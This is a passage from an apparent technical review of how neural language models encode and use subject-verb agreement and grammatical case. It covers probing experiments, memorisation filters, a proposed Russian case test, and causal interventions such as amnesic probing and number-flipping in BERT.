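Since no text had linked "wugs" with plural verbs, familiar pairs can't directly explain this, though they may contribute indirectly. During training, the vector for "wug" moved towards those of real singular nouns, and the vector for "wugs" towards those of real plurals. The models may then have treated the new words like the real nouns nearby. Studdiford and Misra regard this as a form of abstraction built up from individual words, which seems fair, since the noun vectors are organised by number. However, their results concern two recent decoders and don't show that BERT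 could do the same.

### How the preference develops

Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tracked accuracy on agreement during the training of PolyPythia, a set of decoders with 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten versions of each size, each with a different random starting point. Average accuracy rises fairly smoothly, but the results for individual conditions show three phases.

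At first the models nearly always choose the more frequent verb form. For "to be" this is "is", and for most other verbs it is the plural, such as "admire". Then they start to choose the form that agrees with the noun just before the verb, which for "to be" happens between about steps 128 and 512 of training. They get better at "The athletes are" and worse at "The athlete near the bikes is", which they had got right only because "is" is more frequent. After that, accuracy improves in all conditions.

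Michaelov and Arnett connect the first two phases with earlier findings that language models learn the frequencies of single words first, then of word pairs, then of longer sequences. The second phase comes later for verbs that the vocabulary splits in two, like "admires", as one would expect if the models need a longer sequence to link the ending to the noun. So the models may be learning patterns over longer and longer stretches of text instead of one general rule. The steady improvement with attractors is harder to explain this way, because there the noun preceding the verb differs in number from the subject. The analysis is exploratory, and Michaelov and Arnett caution against strong conclusions. An encoder might go through different phases, since it can also see the words after the verb.

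Familiar word pairs may even help a model learn the agreement rule. In *Collocational bootstrapping*, Hobbs and McCoy (2026) trained small two-layer decoders on 12,000 artificial sentences such as "the singer by the dancer sings". All the nouns in a training sentence had the same number, so the verb could have been agreeing with its subject, the nearest noun or the first noun. The only clue was that each verb occurred more often with some subjects than with others.

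The researchers used a parameter α to control how unevenly each verb's subjects were distributed. The probability of a verb's *r*-th most common subject was proportional to 1/*r*^α. Each verb form had 30 possible subjects in training, and the researchers held back ten more. At α = 0, all 30 were equally likely, at about 3% each. At α = 1.4, the most common subject accounted for about 41% of the sentences and the next for 15%. At α = 3, the most common subject accounted for 83%.

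The hardest test used new subject-verb pairs and attractors on both sides of the subject, as in "By the climbers the driver by the writers hunts". Models trained with low α failed because their training data didn't indicate which noun the verb agrees with. Models trained with high α had learned particular pairs and couldn't extend the pattern to new ones. With α around 1.4, models were nearly perfect, although no training sentence had shown that the verb agrees with the subject rather than another noun.

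Hobbs and McCoy also fitted α to 2.8 million subject-verb pairs from adults' speech to children and got 1.43. The match is striking, but they don't draw strong conclusions from it, because real speech differs in many ways from their 80 nouns and 80 verb forms. The experiment does show that a model can learn from familiar pairs and still end up with a rule that works without them. So an effect of familiarity in a trained model is weak evidence that it has no rule.

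### Hiding the word or its surroundings

A model can often use a neighbouring preposition or adjective as a shortcut to a word's case. Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) measured how much information comes from each part of the sentence in *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*. They trained probes on mBERT and XLM-R to predict the case, gender, number or tense of a word in a correct sentence. The 247 tasks covered 42 languages. Each task had 2,000 training examples, and no target word occurred in both the training and the test set.

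They then hid parts of the sentences and trained the probes again. As a baseline they used a small recurrent network that reads characters and learns only from the probing data. Average accuracy, in percent, was:

| What they hid or changed | mBERT | XLM-R | Character baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.4 | 91.8 | 85.0 |
| The two words before the target | 88.4 | 90.3 | 84.2 |
| The two words after it | 89.1 | 90.9 | 85.1 |
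| Two words on each side | 86.0 | 87.9 | 83.8 |
| The order of all the other words | 84.6 | 86.1 | 83.4 |
| The target word itself | 75.8 | 80.0 | 60.2 |

With the target hidden, the probes on XLM-R still reach 80%, about 20 points more than the baseline, so the encoder must have learned about context during its training. With the target visible, some tasks need hardly any such knowledge. For verb number, XLM-R scores 97.0% and the baseline 95.1%, because the verb's ending nearly always shows its number. The gap is wider for noun case, where the scores are 91.4% and 78.9%.

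Case was also the feature whose accuracy fell most when the context was hidden, but the drop varied a lot between languages. In Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian, hiding the context made almost no difference, since the noun's ending usually shows its case. In the Slavic languages, hiding the two words before the noun lowered accuracy moderately, while hiding the two words after it did not lower it. In Hindi and Urdu, hiding the two following words lowered accuracy by more than a fifth, because markers such as the ergative *ne* come after the noun.

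To measure more exactly how much each word contributed, Acs and colleagues calculated Shapley values. They grouped the words into nine positions relative to the target and tested all 512 combinations of hidden and visible positions. A position's Shapley value is its average contribution over these combinations. The target word accounted for more than half of the total in both encoders, and the words before it contributed more than the words after it. For grammatical case in Hindi proper nouns, however, the next word contributed over 70% and the name itself had a negative value.

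A good score for Russian case may therefore depend heavily on prepositions and modifiers, and a Russian subject has no preposition. These probes, like Li and Subramani's, predict features of correct words, so they don't show whether an encoder detects a wrong case.

### Memorised sentences and rare ones

A model may prefer a test sentence to its corrupted version simply because it memorized the sentence in training. Taktasheva and colleagues therefore kept only sentences that none of their models seemed to have seen. Much of the training text isn't public, so they judged this with a score called Min-K%.

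The score is based on the idea that a model rarely assigns very low probabilities to words in sentences from its training text. It is the average log probability of the K% of word pieces with the lowest probabilities in the sentence. If the score is above a threshold, the sentence counts as seen in training. RuBLiMP sets K to 60.

Suppose that a model gives the five pieces of a sentence the probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01. The lowest 60% are the last three, and the average of their logarithms is −2.8. Replacing the least probable word with a technical term that has a probability of 0.0001 lowers the average to −4.4. With a threshold of −3.5, the filter removes the first sentence as seen and keeps the second as unseen, even if neither was in the model's training data.

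Taktasheva and colleagues compared accuracy on filtered pairs with accuracy on random pairs from the same pool. Most models did worse on the filtered pairs, by up to 12 percentage points. The encoders trained only on Russian lost 4 to 5 points, and mBERT and XLM-R lost 10 to 11. RemBERT and mDeBERTa gained 1 to 3 points, but their accuracy was close to chance.

The losses may not show how much of the scores came from memory. The researchers acknowledge that the filter may select rare vocabulary and may miss sentences that the models did see. The pattern of losses also fits rare words better than memory. Memory should help most in models trained only on Russian, but these lost the least. Rare words should do most harm to multilingual models, which have seen less Russian and split its words into more pieces, and these did lose the most. This evidence is only suggestive, because the Russian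 models are better overall and may cope better with any kind of difficulty.

Publication dates would separate the effects of memory and word rarity more cleanly, because an encoder released in 2019 can't have memorised an article written in 2023. One could compare the model's accuracy on old and new sentences with equally rare words. Any remaining advantage for the old sentences would be much more likely to come from memory, though changes in topic could also contribute.

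### A design for testing subject case

Several of these controls fit together in a test of whether an encoder knows which case a Russian subject needs. If the right answer were always the nominative, a model that always chose the nominative would get full marks. The test therefore needs items in which the same noun is the object. Russian word order helps here, because the object can come first. Take the nouns *studentka* ("student") and *sosedka* ("neighbour"), with the accusatives *studentku* and *sosedku*, and the verb *vstretit* ("will meet"):

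| Sentence with a gap | Meaning | Right form |
|---|---|---|
| *V subbotu ___ vstretit sosedku* | On Saturday the student will meet the neighbour | *studentka* |
| *V subbotu ___ vstretit sosedka* | On Saturday the neighbour will meet the student | *studentku* |
| *V subbotu sosedku vstretit ___* | On Saturday the student will meet the neighbour | *studentka* |
| *V subbotu sosedka vstretit ___* | On Saturday the neighbour will meet the student | *studentku* |

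A model passes the set only if it gets all four right, which happens by guessing in one set out of 16. Always choosing the nominative gets two right, and so does treating the first noun as the subject. Both nouns are feminine and singular, so verb agreement doesn't show which one is the subject. A second set with the nouns exchanged would cancel any effect of students meeting neighbours more often than neighbours meet students.

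The phrase *v subbotu* ("on Saturday") blocks another shortcut, which is to give the two nouns different endings. *Subbotu* is also accusative, so in two of the sentences the right answer repeats an ending already in the sentence. A model could still rely on each clause having one nominative, but that is close to the rule being tested.

The nouns should cover a range of frequencies, including some that are more common in the accusative than in the nominative. In the Georgian study, the ergative was far rarer than the other two cases, so its low scores were hard to interpret. The encoder's tokenizer should also split both forms of a noun into the same number of pieces. For models trained on Wikipedia, one can search the training text for the exact test sentences and drop any that occur. Object-first sentences can sound odd out of context, so native speakers should check the remaining sentences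 without being told which version is meant to be correct.

An invented noun could replace the visible one. A sentence such as *Zdes' zhivet odna vugla* ("A vugla lives here") would have to introduce it, since *vugla* might otherwise be the accusative of a masculine noun. The encoder would then have to infer the missing noun's role from the ending of a word absent from its training data.

Besides counting passes, one can measure how far the encoder's preference changes with the noun's role. For each sentence, let

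*m* = ln P(*studentka*) − ln P(*studentku*).

The next step is to subtract the average *m* of the two sentences that need the accusative from the average *m* of the two that need the nominative. A constant preference for one form adds the same amount to all four values, so it cancels out, as does a constant preference for nominatives before the verb. If the four values, in the order of the table, are 2.3, 0.7, 1.3 and −0.3, the encoder fails the set because it prefers *studentka* in the second sentence. But the difference is 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6, whereas an encoder that ignored the noun's role would score about 0. This encoder responds to the role, but its preference for the nominative is strong enough to make one of the four answers wrong.

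## Whether encoders use the agreement information they hold

A probe can tell almost perfectly from BERT's vectors whether a noun is singular or plural, but BERT need not use that information when it chooses between "is" and "are". In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes to tell from BERT's last layer whether a word begins a phrase. The probes were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. Yet when the researchers erased this information, BERT's word predictions were as accurate as before (94.2% against 94.0%). Erasing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy to 61.9%. Across six properties, the probes' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much erasure lowered BERT's accuracy, though six is a small sample.

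Such an experiment, called an intervention, changes the vectors partway through the computation, runs the remaining layers, and tests whether the output changes.

### Erasing and flipping number

To erase number, researchers first collect the vectors of singular and plural nouns at one layer and train a linear probe on them. The probe learns a direction *θ*. Ignoring a constant, it labels a vector *r* singular if the product *θ*ᵀ*r* is positive and plural if it is negative. They then subtract the part of *r* that lies along *θ*:

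*r*′ = (*I* − *θθ*ᵀ/‖*θ*‖²) *r*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. Suppose that *θ* is (3, 4) and the vector for "author" is (2, 1). The product is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10, and ‖*θ*‖² is 25, so the formula subtracts 10/25 of *θ*, or (1.2, 1.6). The new vector is (0.8, −0.6), and its product with *θ* is 0. Every other vector also ends up with a product of 0, so this probe can no longer distinguish singular from plural. A new probe may still find number in another direction, so researchers repeat the procedure until a probe does no better than always guessing the more common number.

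Number can also be flipped instead of erased. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, use the formula

*h̃* = *h* − *α* Σ *λ*ⱼ*b*ⱼ,

where each *b*ⱼ is a number direction scaled to length 1 and *λ*ⱼ is how far *h* extends along it. With *α* = 1, this is the same as erasing. With *α* = 2, it produces a mirror image. In the example, *b* is (0.6, 0.8) and *λ* is 2, so "author" becomes (−0.4, −2.2), which the probe labels plural with the same confidence as before.

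Flipping the agreement information is a more convincing test than erasing it. If BERT uses this information, erasing it should reduce BERT to guessing, but general damage to its vectors might do the same. Flipping it should make BERT reliably choose the wrong verb form, which random damage would be unlikely to cause.

### Where BERT keeps the subject's number

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, erased number in the smaller BERT and tested it on the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues with the verb masked. They changed either the subject's vector or the vector at the masked verb, one layer at a time. Layer 0 is the input, before any context. The table shows how many percentage points of agreement accuracy BERT lost:

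| Layer | Number erased at the subject | Number erased at the masked verb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 4 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

A loss of about 30 points leaves BERT no better than a program that always answers "singular", so BERT uses the number information that the probes find. The model relies on the subject's vector in the early layers and on the verb's vector in the last few.

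At layers 7 and 8, neither erasure lowers accuracy much, possibly because other words also carry the subject's number by then. To test this, Lasri and colleagues blocked attention between words. Blocking only the masked verb's attention to the subject lowered accuracy by about 10 points, even over several layers. Blocking every word's attention to the subject lowered it by up to 40 points, with the largest loss for layers 2 to 8. Most of the information therefore seems to reach the verb through other words. A 40-point loss puts accuracy below chance, perhaps because BERT then makes the verb agree with another noun.

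Hao and Linzen flipped the number encoded in BERT's vectors for sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy". Changing the vectors of all the words at layer 8 lowered BERT's accuracy from 91.7% to 15.4%. Changing only the subject's vector lowered it to 57.5% at layer 8 and to nearly zero at any layer up to the sixth. Changing the subject alone had no effect in "The author that admires the teachers ___ happy", where the verb "admires" also shows that the subject is singular. The main results were similar in 25 other BERT models trained from different random starting points. But these sentences all follow one template, and Hao and Linzen caution that other factors may matter in natural text. They also used *α* = 5 for these results, which moves vectors well past their mirror image and would turn the vector (2, 1) in the example into (−4, −7).

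Lasri and colleagues found different directions for grammatical number in nouns and verbs. Erasing the verb directions from the subject did not harm performance, and neither did erasing the noun directions from the masked verb. The two sets of directions were roughly opposite in the first six layers and mostly at right angles in later ones. The ending *-s* may explain the early opposition, since it marks plural nouns but singular verbs, and a word without it, like "hit", can be a singular noun or a plural verb.

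This difference can mislead an experimenter. Hao and Linzen saw no effect in layers 10 to 12 when they used directions learned from nouns, and could have concluded that BERT ignores number there. But accuracy at layer 12 fell to 7.6% when they used directions learned at the verb.

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) altered information about relative clauses rather than number, by changing how strongly a masked verb's vector marked it as being inside one. The verb was outside the clause, so strengthening the mark should favour the wrong form. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), the results suggest that BERT uses clause boundaries when it predicts agreement. The effects were smaller than those for number, and Hao and Linzen put them at 35 points at most.

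### Damage to other information

The main objection to interventions is that removing a direction may destroy more than the intended property. The usual control is to remove the same number of random directions. When Elazar and colleagues erased detailed parts of speech from BERT, they removed 585 of its 768 dimensions and accuracy fell from 94.1% to 12.3%, but removing 585 random directions lowered it to 56.5%. Nearly half of the damage may therefore have had nothing to do with parts of speech. Lasri and colleagues removed at most 70 directions. Random removal caused a loss of 3 to 6 points at the input and no more than 1 point in any later layer, so the number of directions removed can't explain the losses of around 30 points.

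Removing the number directions might also remove something related to number, such as whether a noun can be counted, and a comparison with random directions can't rule this out. Elazar and colleagues therefore gave the erased property back to the model as an extra input and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing that property is enough to explain the damage. Accuracy recovered for most properties but not fully for grammatical roles such as subject and object. Swapping the noun and verb directions is a partial check for number, since it removed directions that carry real information without hurting performance.

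Hao and Linzen tested for side effects by changing the vectors of words other than nouns and verbs. Moving these vectors along the number directions did not worsen BERT's predictions for the words, while moving them along eight random directions raised perplexity by a factor of 52.8. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula multiplies a vector's existing component along a direction, and words without number probably have a small one along the number directions. The test also can't show whether the nouns and verbs lost other information.

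Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, trained separate probes on BERT to check whether an intervention fully changed the subject's number (completeness) and whether it left the number of another noun before the verb alone (selectivity). In the last layer, on scales from 0 to 1, the best flipping method scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity, while the erasing method that Elazar and Lasri used scored 0.33 and 0.78. No method was reliable in every layer. Canby and colleagues suggest that erasing does badly because every English noun has number, so an erased vector corresponds to no real sentence. If erasing is this incomplete, a model whose accuracy doesn't change afterwards may still be using the property, though a large loss of accuracy is harder to dismiss.

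An intervention can also improve a model's performance, and damage to the model can't explain an improvement. *Language Models as Models of Language* describes an early experiment that adjusted a network's activations to move a probe's prediction of grammatical number closer to the correct answer, and the network's agreement accuracy rose.

### Agreement neurons in several languages

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) changed individual neurons instead of directions. The encoders they tested were mBERT and five monolingual models (English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish). They left out XLM-R because it splits too many of the test words into pieces.

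They ran each model on a sentence such as "The doctor near the cars ___ it" and on the same sentence with "doctors". Then they copied one neuron's value from the plural run into the singular run. This has an advantage over erasing, because the neuron takes a value that it really has in another sentence. The effect is the relative change in

*y* = P(plural verb) / P(singular verb).

If *y* doubles, the effect is 1. The wrong verb can still be less probable than the correct one when the effect is large. If *y* rises from 0.001 to 0.341, the effect is 340, but the singular is still almost three times as probable as the plural.

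In mBERT, the 30 neurons with the largest effects on agreement overlapped substantially across English sentence structures. Two random sets of 30 would share at least one neuron only about 9% of the time. The agreement neurons had almost no overlap with those that mattered most for common word pairs such as "coaxial cable" or plausible combinations such as "red apple", which is evidence that mBERT doesn't handle agreement only through familiar word pairs. Which layers mattered depended on whether the subject was right next to the verb.

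mBERT seldom shared its top neurons between languages. For most pairs of structures, the overlap was no greater than chance, while in XGLM, a multilingual decoder, it was significant. mBERT did use similar layers across languages.

Copying a selected group of neurons sometimes had a much larger effect than copying all of them, which is equivalent to changing the subject itself. For adjacent subjects and verbs in mBERT, the largest effect was about 340, while the effect of copying all neurons was close to 0. Mueller and colleagues infer that many neurons work against agreement and that tests of a model's output underestimate its sensitivity to syntax. This may be right, but copying only some neurons mixes values from two sentences and puts the model in a state it never reaches by itself. Its response may therefore be weak evidence of how it normally processes sentences. An average of relative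 changes can also depend heavily on a few sentences where *y* was initially tiny.

### Newer experiments, and none on case

Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 papers on syntax in language models up to July 2025 and found that only 19% used interventions. For encoders, a brief search found no interventions on agreement from 2025 or 2026, and none on case from any year.

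The recent experiments are on decoders. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) looked for a single direction that controls verb number in one language, then applied it to others, including Russian. The direction transferred between languages in all four of their models, and did so better when the languages had similar grammar. This seems to conflict with the finding of separate neurons in mBERT, but one direction can be spread thinly over hundreds of neurons, so a list of the top 30 neurons could easily miss it. The difference between encoders and decoders may also matter.

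*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses no probe. It moves a decoder's vector in the direction that most raises the score of the wrong verb relative to the right one. The method scored well on completeness and selectivity. But because it is designed to change the verb, a changed verb is weaker evidence that the model normally relies on the subject's number.

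An experiment on Russian case could follow the same steps. One could find the directions that separate nominatives from accusatives and use them to flip the vector of *sosedku* from accusative to nominative in *V subbotu ___ vstretit sosedku* ("On Saturday the student will meet the neighbour"). If the encoder uses case to determine who meets whom, it should prefer the accusative *studentku* in the gap to the correct *studentka*.

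### Errors in practical tasks

A more indirect test of whether an encoder uses grammatical information is to add errors to its input and check whether it still performs its task. Yin and colleagues trained encoders for tasks such as judging whether a review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. They then added the eight types of learner error from their probing experiments to the test items that each model got right.

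When the researchers drew errors in the proportions found in learners' essays, between 2% and 10% of the correct answers changed, depending on the model and the task (2% to 7% for BERT). The corrupted texts had errors in about 13% to 15% of their words, compared with 6% in the learner corpus.

They also had a program search for the most damaging errors while changing at most 15% of the words. The simplest version of this search changed 25% to 34% of BERT's answers and 20% to 31% of RoBERTa's. In successful attacks on three tasks, agreement errors were the second most common type for both encoders, after badly chosen words, and made up about a fifth of the errors used.

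The ranking uses raw counts, so it also reflects how often the program could make each kind of error. The program had ten synonyms to try for a word but only one wrong form for a present-tense verb. Nouns offer at least as many opportunities as verbs, and a wrong noun number usually also just adds or removes an *-s*. Yet the program used agreement errors about four times as often as noun number errors against BERT, so the encoder seems particularly sensitive to changes in the verb.

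This sensitivity need not come from grammar. "Love" and "loves" have different input vectors, so a classifier that only added up evidence from single words could change its answer when one replaced the other. The most harmful type of error, replacing a word with a synonym, supports this reading because it often leaves the sentence grammatical. Misplaced adverbs break the grammar but were among the least harmful errors. Linking the harm to agreement would require making the same change of verb form in sentences where it corrects an error, and showing that it does less damage there.

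An unchanged answer also doesn't show that the encoder missed the error. "The acting are wonderful" is still a positive review, even to a reader who notices the mistake. RoBERTa was the most robust encoder in these attacks, but its vectors also gave the best results when Yin and colleagues trained probes to detect errors. Training BERT on some corrupted examples made it more robust, raising its accuracy on corrupted sentence pairs from 46% to 82% with little change on clean ones. BERT may have learned that the errors didn't matter for the task.
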